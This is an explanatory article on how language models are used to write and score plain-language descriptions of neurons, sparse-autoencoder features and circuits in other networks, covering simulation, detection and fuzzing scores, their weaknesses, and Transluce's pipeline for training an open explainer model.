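# Automated description of neurons, features and circuits by language models

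## What is being described, and why use a language model to describe it?

Automated description is the use of a language model to write short, plain-language accounts of what the internal parts of another neural network respond to and do. A typical description is a single phrase, such as "terms related to reinforcement learning" for a unit whose output rises on words like "off-policy". The practice belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this study is needed because developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so someone has to examine the trained network to find out.

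Two models are always involved. The subject model is the network under study, and the explainer writes the description. A component is any part of the subject model that the explainer describes, such as a neuron, feature or circuit.

### One sentence through a transformer

Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". To reach the right continuation, "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Our example model is Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, because much of the research uses it. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer, a stack of layers (32 here) that all have the same design.

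The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every layer adds something. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions, so that at "is" a head can bring in something about "capital" from six words back. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. If r is the residual stream, a the output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP, layer i computes

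r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i).

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

Each layer of this model has an MLP with 14,336 neurons. For each token, a neuron computes one number, its activation, from the vector z that enters the MLP. The activation is SiLU(w·z) × (v·z), where w and v are weights learned in training and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

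Because the factor v·z can be negative, the activation can be large in either direction, and the two extremes may go with different kinds of text. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research lab Transluce, shows a neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose most negative activations occur on texts about Portland and Puget Sound, and whose most positive ones occur on texts about the eastern Sierra and beers from the east coast. "West coast at one end, east at the other" describes this neuron well, but many neurons are much harder to describe.

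### Mixed neurons, and how a sparse autoencoder separates them

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated kinds of text polysemantic. An explainer could list all four, but the list would give a reader little idea of what the network uses the neuron for.

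The usual explanation for this is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of text than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few of the properties are present at once, and it means that any single neuron takes part in many combinations. Superposition may not be necessary, as a calculation by Bricken and colleagues suggests. In their example, a network has one on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Because training reduces loss, it favours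 the neuron that fires on both. The group uses this to explain why they failed to get neurons that each represent one property by training models with very sparse activations.

Their alternative was to leave the model alone and rewrite its activations afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is the fixed decoder direction of one feature. Each f is that feature's activation, which is zero or positive, and b is a constant. The SAE computes the f values from x with one layer of weights, setting negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the f values. The penalty pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained on eight billion activation vectors, and their main run decomposed the activations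 of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Many of these features had a recognisable subject, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

The number of features depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. In a dictionary of 512 features, one covered base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three did. One fired more on letters in base64 and another fired more on digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it fired more on a token that decodes to six spaces, and worked out that it fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text. "Base64 strings" would have been a tolerable description of any of the three, but it would have missed the differences between them.

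The reconstruction is also incomplete. When the researchers replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's output, the model kept 79% of the MLP's benefit to its predictions. A dictionary of 131,072 features, trained with a weaker sparsity penalty, raised that to 94.5%.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce one behaviour, such as the neurons that lead from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Steering means raising or lowering a component's activation and watching the output. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez gives the example of Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude", a chatbot that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because its developers had fixed a feature at a high value. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. For example, a researcher might run the model on "The parents", give one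 neuron the activation it had on "The parent", and check whether the preferred verb moves from "are" towards "is".

### Too many components to label by hand

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 MLP neurons. One public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features per layer, or about four million across 32 layers. Choi and colleagues found that a human expert took about 3.6 minutes per neuron to describe only one end of its activation range. At that pace, the neurons alone would take about 27,500 hours, or fourteen years of full-time work, and the features would take well over a century. Each new model would require the same work again.

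The same group's automated pipeline described both ends of every neuron for about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in all. Features can be cheaper to describe. EleutherAI, an open research group, put the cost of describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 as the explainer, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### Neurons or features?

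The method of description hardly depends on the unit being described. Choi and colleagues define their task for any function that maps a model's internal state to a number, which includes both neurons and SAE features. For several years, most of the field chose to describe features.

Bricken and colleagues had good evidence for choosing features over neurons. Descriptions written by Anthropic's Claude predicted activations significantly better for features than for neurons. In a second test, a model had to judge from the description alone whether the component makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the paper edition of work Anthropic first released in 2024, extends the comparison to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In a manual inspection of 50 neurons and 50 features,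 the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Features also did better than neurons in a comparison of 100 randomly chosen examples of each.

All of this concerns how easy a single component is to interpret. A different question is how many components a researcher needs in order to account for a behaviour, and here the common belief was that neurons would do badly, because a behaviour would be smeared over too many of them. In January 2026 researchers at Transluce and Stanford reported otherwise. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a standard test of subject-verb agreement on Llama 3.1 8B, with pairs such as "The parents" (are) and "The parent" (is). Their measure m is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They estimated how much m depends on each component, kept the top k components as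 the circuit, and set every other component to its average activation. The circuit's faithfulness is then

(m with the circuit only − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing),

where "nothing" means that every component sits at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness is the same fraction after the researchers knock out the circuit and keep everything else, and there the ideal is 0.

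According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons underrated neurons for two reasons. First, they used the MLP's output vector, whose individual coordinates have no special status, instead of the neuron activations, where the nonlinear function acts on each number separately. Switching to the activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Second, they used a noisy method to estimate each component's influence. A better method, RelP, replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear stand-ins when it computes gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is as sparse as the circuits built from SAE features.

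They then traced the Dallas question in the Instruct version of the model. The method returned 257 neurons, and the researchers hand-picked 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, among them "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected, but steering the "state" group did not change it. The steering results are some evidence for the circuit. The tidy diagram is weaker evidence, because choosing 23 of 257 neurons for the clarity of their descriptions more or less guarantees a tidy diagram, and the other 234 also had high influence scores. Subject-verb agreement, meanwhile, is among the simplest behaviours a language model has. Even in a small circuit, each neuron can respond to a mixture of things that no phrase describes.

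*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides some data on that last worry. It compares neurons with the features of transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what an MLP layer computes from its input instead of reconstructing one activation vector. On the texts that activate a component most strongly, neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features. On texts sampled from the whole range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse. So a description written from a neuron's top examples can fit those examples well and still be wrong about much of what the neuron responds to. Learned features are also better at detecting narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature that best detected the phrase and looked at the text that activated it most. That text contained the phrase in 75.6%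 of cases, compared with close to zero for the best neurons.

The same study also found problems with transcoder features. Across 13 public transcoders, many features were near-copies of single neurons, and in late layers these copies often accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. They were also the only features that reliably reappeared when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. If a feature disappears on retraining, its description at least partly describes that particular dictionary rather than the subject model. It remains unsettled whether neurons or features are the better unit to describe, and the evidence in the rest of the field comes from both.

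### From paid annotators to language models

Automatic labelling is older than the language models that now do it. In computer vision, tools such as NetDissect matched each neuron to an entry in a fixed list of concepts, which meant that they could only find what somebody had thought to put on the list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes free text. The researchers represented each neuron by its exemplars, the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions marked. For about 20,000 neurons in seven vision networks they paid three people each to describe what the regions had in common, which gave 60,000 annotations. From these they trained one model of p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d for exemplars E, and another of p(d), the probability of that description for any neuron at all. MILAN picks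 the description with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d),

with λ set to 0.2. The second term marks down stock phrases that would suit almost anything. On a version of the image classifier AlexNet that the training had left out, MILAN's descriptions scored 0.38 for similarity to the human ones, against 0.24 for NetDissect. It could find a neuron for splashes of water, which no concept list had. It also called brass instruments noodle dishes, and *CoSy* (2024), a later paper on how to evaluate such descriptions, names the obvious constraint: MILAN depends on a hand-collected dataset and is hard to use beyond it.

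General-purpose language models removed that constraint, because they could already read examples and say what the examples had in common. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Open pipelines and explainer models trained specifically for the task followed. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents one such pipeline, and Transluce trained one such explainer. Other groups built agents by giving the explainer model tools. One of these agents, MAIA, generates or edits images, reads the neuron's activations on them, and uses the results to plan its next experiment (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024).

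### What activates a component, and what the component does

Most of these systems describe the inputs on which a component is active. Choi and colleagues state that their descriptions cover what a model represents but not how it gets from one representation to the next. For example, one layer-23 neuron in the Dallas circuit has the automatic description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". That may be a fine account of when the neuron fires, but a reader could not learn from it alone that the neuron helps to produce the name of the capital. Arora and colleagues found that out by steering. Across 50 questions about state capitals, changing this neuron's activation alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of cases.

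An account of how the model computes would have to include both effects of that kind and the connections between components. *ADAG* (2026), from the same team, does part of this. It sorts the neurons of a circuit into groups and writes two descriptions for each group, one of the input tokens that drive it and one of the outputs it contributes to. A language model then merges the two descriptions into a summary for human readers.

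## How is a description scored?

Suppose an explainer labels a neuron "the city of Paris". A reader who knows only this phrase should be able to mark where the neuron will be active in a new text. If the marks are mostly right, the phrase is a good description of what activates the neuron. Almost every score in use is a version of this test, with a language model in place of the reader.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) defines a score in general terms as a function that takes a network, a set of texts and a description, and returns one number. According to the paper, researchers have not agreed on which function to use and often pick one without a theoretical reason. The choice of texts also matters a great deal.

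### Explain, simulate, score

Most later work adapts a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. They applied it to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator.

The first step is to write an explanation. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI group ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, kept the five with the highest activation on any single token. GPT-4 received these as a list, with one token and its activation on each line, and wrote a short phrase as the explanation.

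In the second step, GPT-4 gets the phrase and a text that the explainer has not seen, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. Raw activations have a different range for each neuron, so the prompts use a common scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10. The simulator does not simply pick one of these numbers. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the scoring code keeps only the probabilities of the tokens "0" to "10", rescales them to sum to 1, and takes the expected value. If the simulator gives 60% to 0, 30% to 8 and 10% to 10, the prediction is

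0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.4.

The likeliest single answer here was 0, which would have hidden the simulator's considerable doubt.

A separate prompt for every token would be slow. The faster variant writes the whole text once, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation, and reads the probabilities the model gave to the numbers at each of those places, so one pass covers the whole text. This method requires access to probabilities for tokens inside the prompt, and Paulo and colleagues point out that the providers of the best closed models do not offer this.

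The third step compares the predictions with the true activations. The simulation score is their Pearson correlation. If a is the true activation on a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are the averages over all tokens in all the test texts, then

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²].

A score of 1 means the predictions, plotted against the true values, fall on a rising straight line, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation.

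### A worked example

For example, we could use a five-token text to score a precise and a vague description of a neuron that responds strongly to "Paris" and weakly to "Lyon".

| | Trains | from | Paris | reach | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "the city of Paris" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "travel in France" | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

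The true activations average 2. Their deviations from that average are (−2, −2, 6, −2, 0), and the squares of the deviations add up to 48. The precise predictions also average 2, with deviations of (−2, −2, 8, −2, −2) and squares that add up to 80. Multiplying the two sets of deviations token by token and adding the products gives 60, so r = 60/√(48 × 80), or about 0.97. For the vague description, the deviations are (0, −4, 4, 0, 0). Their squares add up to 32, as do their products with the true deviations, so r = 32/√(48 × 32), or about 0.82.

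The order is right, but 0.82 is a generous score for a description that predicts activity on two tokens where the neuron is silent. Correlation only measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the neuron's actual activity. It ignores scale, so (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) would score the same 0.97 as (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). It also ignores any constant added to every prediction, so a simulator that predicted substantial activity everywhere, with (5, 5, 6, 5, 5), would also score 0.97.

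R² gives different results because it counts the size of the errors. It is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the variation in the true values (48 here). The precise predictions have an R² of 0.83 and the vague ones 0.25, while (5, 5, 6, 5, 5) has −0.83, which is worse than predicting the average everywhere. It is still reasonable to use correlation, because nobody could work out from the phrase "the city of Paris" what units a neuron's activations are in, and a score that depended on getting the units right would mostly measure luck.

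### Which texts to test on

Most neurons are active so rarely that a small random sample of text may contain no activations. The correlation is then undefined, because the true values do not vary. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activate the neuron most, called the top-and-random set. Atkinson and Feucht mention a second reason for using this set. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple description that holds everywhere, and top-and-random scoring gives some idea of how well the method would do if polysemanticity were no longer a problem. Paulo and colleagues accept the mixture as a way to reduce noise with little compute, but point out that it introduces bias.

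The mixture also makes part of the score easy to get. If the Paris example included a second text of five tokens on which the neuron is silent, someone who predicted 1 on every token of the first text and 0 on every token of the second would get a correlation of about 0.42 without knowing which word matters. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for this effect in the data that OpenAI released. The top-activating texts come first in those files, and a rule that predicts activity on the first five texts and none on the rest scored 0.227 across 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulations, which used the descriptions, scored 0.160. Chen found the rule after looking at the data, so its score is somewhat inflated. Even so, a simulation score of 0.2 on such a set is little evidence that a description is good.

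### Why the GPT-2 scores were low

Most of the scores were low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the OpenAI data, reports an average of 0.15 over all neurons, with scores falling in deeper layers. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 and the original prompt to generate new descriptions for ten random neurons in each layer, and got an average of 0.12 with a GPT-3.5 model as simulator. Bills and colleagues found over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, with scores of at least 0.8, but said that most of these were not very interesting.

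A low score has at least three possible causes: the description is poor, the simulator misinterprets a good description, or no short description exists. The OpenAI group worked on all three. They were able to raise scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and then revise its description based on the neuron's activations on them. Larger simulators did better than smaller ones, but not as well as humans. Choi and colleagues later fine-tuned an open model specifically for simulation.

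The most striking gain came from replacing single neurons with weighted combinations of neurons in layer 10. The group started from a random combination, had GPT-4 describe and simulate it, adjusted the weights to raise the correlation with the simulated values, and repeated. The resulting combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons in the same layer. Some of this gain is circular, since the procedure adjusts each combination to fit its own description. But the result does show that GPT-4's descriptions and simulations were good enough to allow high scores, and that much of the reason for the low scores was the neurons themselves.

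Prompt format made less difference. Lee and colleagues tried giving the explainer ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens, which cut the prompt to less than half its length. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. The score did not change significantly with GPT-4.

Bills and colleagues also checked correlation against a more direct test, which they called ablation scoring. They ran GPT-2 with the simulated activations in place of a neuron's true ones, and measured D(simulated), the resulting change in the model's next-token probabilities. They then did the same with the neuron fixed at its average activation. The score is

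1 − D(simulated) / D(average).

The score is 1 if replacing the real activations with the simulated ones leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if the simulated activations do no better than a constant. This test took too much compute to run everywhere, but Atkinson and Feucht report that the group found correlation a reasonable proxy for it. The group also confirmed that people prefer higher-scoring descriptions, partly to rule out phrases that help GPT-4 predict activations but mean little to a human.

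### Detection and fuzzing

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names OpenAI's system and Delphi, EleutherAI's open pipeline, as the two that dominate current practice. Paulo and colleagues built Delphi for SAE features, which they argue need a different kind of test. A feature's activation is exactly zero on almost every token, so the main thing to predict is whether the feature is active at all. A description should therefore work as a classifier that separates active texts from inactive ones. Simulation scoring, as researchers usually run it, concentrates on active texts and largely neglects inactive ones.

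In detection, the judge (any capable language model) receives the description and five unmarked texts in shuffled order. It returns a list with a 1 or a 0 for each text. If the description concerns positions in American football, a sentence about a tight end should get a 1 and a sentence about the months in *The Lord of the Rings* a 0. Paulo and colleagues normally use 100 active and 100 inactive texts per feature. They take ten active texts from each tenth of the activation range, so that weak activations count as much as strong ones.

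The usual summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on active and inactive texts. If the judge is right on 9 of 10 active texts and 8 of 10 inactive ones, balanced accuracy is (90% + 80%)/2 = 85%. Plain accuracy is also 85% here (17 of 20) because the two groups are the same size. But with 10 active and 100 inactive texts, a judge that always answered "inactive" would have a plain accuracy of 91% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing. Balanced accuracy doesn't reflect how rare activity is in ordinary text, where a judge that wrongly marked one in five inactive texts as active would produce far more false alarms than true hits.

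Fuzzing applies the same idea to tokens. The judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides, for each text, whether every marked token fits the description. With the football description, marks around "tight end" are correct, but marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on line coaches are wrong, even though the sentence is about football.

Both tests are cheap because the judge model outputs very little text. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge and 100 texts per feature, Paulo and colleagues put the cost for 100,000 features at $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation costs $3,600 with one pass per text and $18,700 with a separate prompt for every token. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, detection costs $5,500 and token-by-token simulation costs $219,100. Delphi's savings therefore depend on which figures one compares, and the factor of about 150 in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*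 is only one possible answer.

Descriptions of SAE features from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, had median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Random descriptions had a median of 0.51 on both tests. The scores therefore depend on a description's content, and a typical description is much better than a random one but still far from reliable.

A description can also do well on one test and badly on the other. One Gemma feature's description, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scores 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When the words "is needed" are marked, the judge agrees that they fit. Without marks it does worse than guessing, because linking verbs also appear in many sentences where the feature doesn't activate. The description gets the kind of token right but is far too vague about the context, and both scores are needed to show this.

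### Surprisal, embeddings and texts written to order

Surprisal scoring has no judge in the ordinary sense. A base language model, one without training as a chat assistant, reads each text twice. The first time the text follows the real description, and the second time it follows a dummy, "Various unrelated sentences". The information value of description z for text x is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | dummy),

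which is positive if the description makes the text easier to predict. A good description should help more on active texts than on inactive ones. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly picked active text has a higher information value than a randomly picked inactive one, so guessing again gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B for this and left it out of their price comparison.

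Embedding scoring treats the description as a search query. A model with 400 million parameters turns the description and each text into vectors. The texts are ranked by how similar their vectors are to the description's, and the score is again the AUROC of this ranking. Embedding scoring is far cheaper than detection, at about $50 per 100,000 features, and a model with seven billion parameters did not do significantly better. Delphi also includes intervention scoring, which concerns a feature's effect on the output rather than the texts that activate it.

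Another way to score a description is to test whether text written to match it activates the component. In SASC, a method that Atkinson and Feucht describe, a language model writes new texts from the description. The score is the component's average activation on these texts minus its average activation on unrelated text, measured in standard deviations. This method catches wrong descriptions but is much worse at catching ones that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all mentions of Paris and the description is "cafés in Paris", every generated text will activate the neuron, so the score won't be lower for leaving out the other mentions.

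### Do the scores agree?

Paulo and colleagues computed five scores for 800 descriptions of Gemma 2 9B features and compared the resulting rankings. Simulation and fuzzing agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75, as do embedding and surprisal, at 0.79. Agreement across these pairs is much lower, at 0.28 for simulation and embedding and 0.15 for simulation and surprisal. Detection falls between the two pairs, correlating more with fuzzing (0.73) and embedding (0.71) than with simulation (0.44). Simulation and fuzzing depend on finding the right token, while the other three depend on recognising the right sort of text, and a description may be good for one purpose and poor for the other.

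The same description can score well on one method and poorly on another. A description of URLs with query parameters scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because it is easy to confirm that marked text belongs to a URL but hard to predict which part of the URL will be active. A description about conjunctions and supplementary information scores 0.73 on simulation, where the simulator correctly picks out the word "plus", but 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence about installation costs has little in common with a phrase about grammar.

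The researchers also asked people to rate how well descriptions fitted particular texts, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). The ratings covered 81 descriptions and 700 texts. Fuzzing scores correlated best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59), surprisal (0.34) and embedding (0.32). This order is weak evidence about which score is the most accurate, because the raters gave their top mark to descriptions that account for the active tokens, which is nearly what the judge assesses in fuzzing.

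### Repeat runs and shortcuts

A score that changes from one run to the next is of little use for comparing descriptions. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent scores are for about 250 SAE features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied one part of the pipeline at a time and computed the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between features divided by the total variance. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score whatever the researchers change, while a value near 0 means that the differences between features are mostly noise.

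Rewording the descriptions hardly affected simulation and detection scores, with intraclass correlations between 0.82 and 0.93, but fuzzing had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.27. Drawing a different random sample of activating texts from the same corpus affected simulation and detection far more. The correlation for detection was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, and for simulation it was about zero on both. Fuzzing was also low, at 0.35 on Pythia and 0.16 on Apertus. For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. A low intraclass correlation can also arise when the features really are about equally good, so these figures may overstate the noise. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four very different corpora. It seems reasonable to trust an average over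 hundreds of features much more than the score of any one of them.

Fuzzing came closest to the human ratings but was very sensitive to wording here. The two groups used different models and computed fuzzing differently, so both results may be right.

Chen found another problem with fuzzing on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores feature descriptions and their scores. The stored active texts are 17-token windows, nearly all with the strongest activation on the middle token, so the middle token is almost always marked. In the inactive texts it almost never is. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 500 features of GPT-2 small without using the description, while the language model judges reached 0.838. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks in the inactive texts are placed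 randomly instead, the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880, against 0.838 for the judges. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks, still reaches 0.969.

In the few cases where the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer, the judges rarely followed it, so they may not have relied on it. But a balanced accuracy of 0.84 doesn't by itself show that the description helped them. Repeating the test with descriptions shuffled between features would check this. When Chen did this for simulation, on windows cut at random places, an open simulator with eight billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. Oikarinen and colleagues ran a related check on the metrics and found that many common ones give the same score after very large changes to the labels marking which inputs contain a concept.

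### Agreement with a reference description

All the scores so far need the component's activations. A language model can instead compare a new description with an existing one, from a human or an earlier method, and grade how closely they match in meaning.

Lee and colleagues did a simpler version of this, using embeddings instead of a judge. They measured how similar their descriptions were to reference descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for the OpenAI project. A language model can probably tell "rising prices" from "falling prices" more reliably than an embedding can, but both methods only measure how similar two labels are. If the reference is "the city of Paris" but the neuron responds to every European capital, the correct description will score lower than a paraphrase of the wrong one.

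Lee and colleagues knew that their reference descriptions were not ground truth, and mostly restricted the comparison to neurons whose references had high simulation scores. With their best-performing prompt format, similarity averaged 0.90 on the 1,000 neurons with the best references, and still 0.85 on random neurons, whose references mostly predict activations badly. High similarity therefore doesn't establish that a description is accurate, since two explainers that see similar exemplars will often make the same mistake. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that similarity was a poor guide to quality, because the descriptions they generated under different conditions stayed very similar even when the scores varied a lot.

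The objection doesn't apply when somebody built the component and so knows the right answer. The OpenAI group made 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with a known meaning, and Lee and colleagues used them as a second test. With so few puzzles, the differences between their prompts were of borderline statistical significance. In a similar test on artificial components, SASC recovered 88% of the known descriptions. For real components the right answer is unknown, so a high agreement score is only as reliable as the reference.

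### The scores compared

| Score | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predictions that rise and fall with the true activations | Errors of scale or offset; on top-and-random sets, much of the difference between finding the right text and finding the right token |
| Detection | Recognising the kind of text that activates the component | Which token is active; excessive breadth, if the inactive texts are all unrelated to the description |
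| Fuzzing | Recognising the tokens that activate the component | The role of context; active tokens without a mark |
| Surprisal | Making active texts easier to predict | Which token is active; patterns that barely change the probability of a whole text |
| Embedding | Similarity in topic between the description and the active texts | Grammatical patterns and single function words |
| Texts written to order | Descriptions whose matching texts activate the component | Everything else that activates it |
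| Reference agreement | The same meaning as an existing description | Whether that description is correct |

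## How was an open model trained to describe neurons from examples?

Researchers can use simulation scores to select the best of many descriptions an explainer writes for the same neuron, then use the best descriptions of a few thousand neurons to train a better explainer. Choi and colleagues at Transluce built a pipeline on this idea in October 2024. They used it to describe every MLP neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained an open explainer with eight billion parameters. Their report has enough detail for another group to rebuild most of the procedure.

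### Collecting the exemplars

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a chat model that first learned from web text, so the group wanted examples of both chat and web text. They combined LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, with ten billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages.

The excerpts are at most 95 tokens long. For a chat, the researchers took the first 95 tokens, including the 30-token header that Llama's chat format places before the first message. For a web page, they took 65 consecutive tokens and put the same header in front, so that the model processed the passage as a user message. This method would probably produce a poor set of exemplars for a neuron that responds mainly to things late in a long conversation.

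The researchers divided the excerpts into three equal parts for training, validation and testing, each with equal numbers of web and chat excerpts. They gave the explainer exemplars from the training part only, compared candidate descriptions on the validation part, and reserved the test part for a final check.

For each neuron, the researchers ranked the excerpts by the highest activation on any single token and kept the top ones. They made a second list for the negative end of the neuron's range and described each end separately, so 458,752 neurons required 917,504 descriptions. Both lists contain only extreme cases, so a neuron's weaker activity has hardly any influence on its descriptions.

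### Asking for many different descriptions

Choi and colleagues found that explainers had trouble with OpenAI's format of one token and its activation per line. The team instead kept the excerpt as running text and put double curly brackets around the most active tokens. The threshold for highlighting is a quantile of the neuron's activations, and the code adjusts it so that each prompt has at least three highlighted tokens. This format leaves out the activation values but keeps the sentence readable.

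The first explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The researchers asked it for k descriptions of each end of each neuron. Each prompt contained instructions, one solved example from OpenAI's 19 neuron puzzles, and 10 to 20 exemplars. For each prompt, the researchers drew a different number and selection of exemplars and a different puzzle, because identical prompts would tend to produce k versions of the same idea, leaving no useful alternative if that idea was wrong.

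Five candidates for the positive end of neuron 8883 in layer 31, L31/N8883 for short, had very different scores:

| Candidate description, shortened | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Delimited terms, especially technical ones | 0.04 |
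| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The exemplars include an English notice to shareholders in capitals, a bug report marked "NOTABUG", a Russian passage about datasets and an Italian one about black holes. They all contain the letters "ab" or the Cyrillic equivalent, but have no subject in common. Only the winning candidate mentions this shared pattern. The candidate that scored 0.28 mentions the capitals and half of the pattern. The one about stability was apparently based on the meaning of words like "stable", when only the spelling mattered, and the one about "delimited terms" seems to describe the curly brackets that the researchers had added.

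All five came from the same explainer. An ordinary one-shot system would have stopped at the first answer, which could easily have been the one about official documentation.

### Training a simulator to choose between them

To choose a description, the pipeline scores each candidate on 25 validation excerpts, the 20 that activate the neuron most and five random ones. The random excerpts penalise broad descriptions, because a simulator given the description "technical terms", for example, will wrongly predict activity in many of them. With 25 candidates for each end of every neuron, the pipeline scores 22.9 million descriptions and runs the simulator on an excerpt about 573 million times.

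Prompting would be far too slow for this, because the prompts are long and only a large model can do the task from instructions alone. Choi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned (trained further) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do nothing but simulate. Its input is a description followed by a text. At each token of the text, the model must predict the neuron's activation, on the usual scale from 0 to 10, instead of the next token. One training example pairs a description about application deadlines with the text "Submissions are due September 1st", and the correct answers are the real neuron's activations on those eight tokens.

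A simulator should be trained on accurate descriptions, but the group needed a simulator to find out which descriptions were accurate. Writing thousands by hand would have been expensive, so they trained twice.

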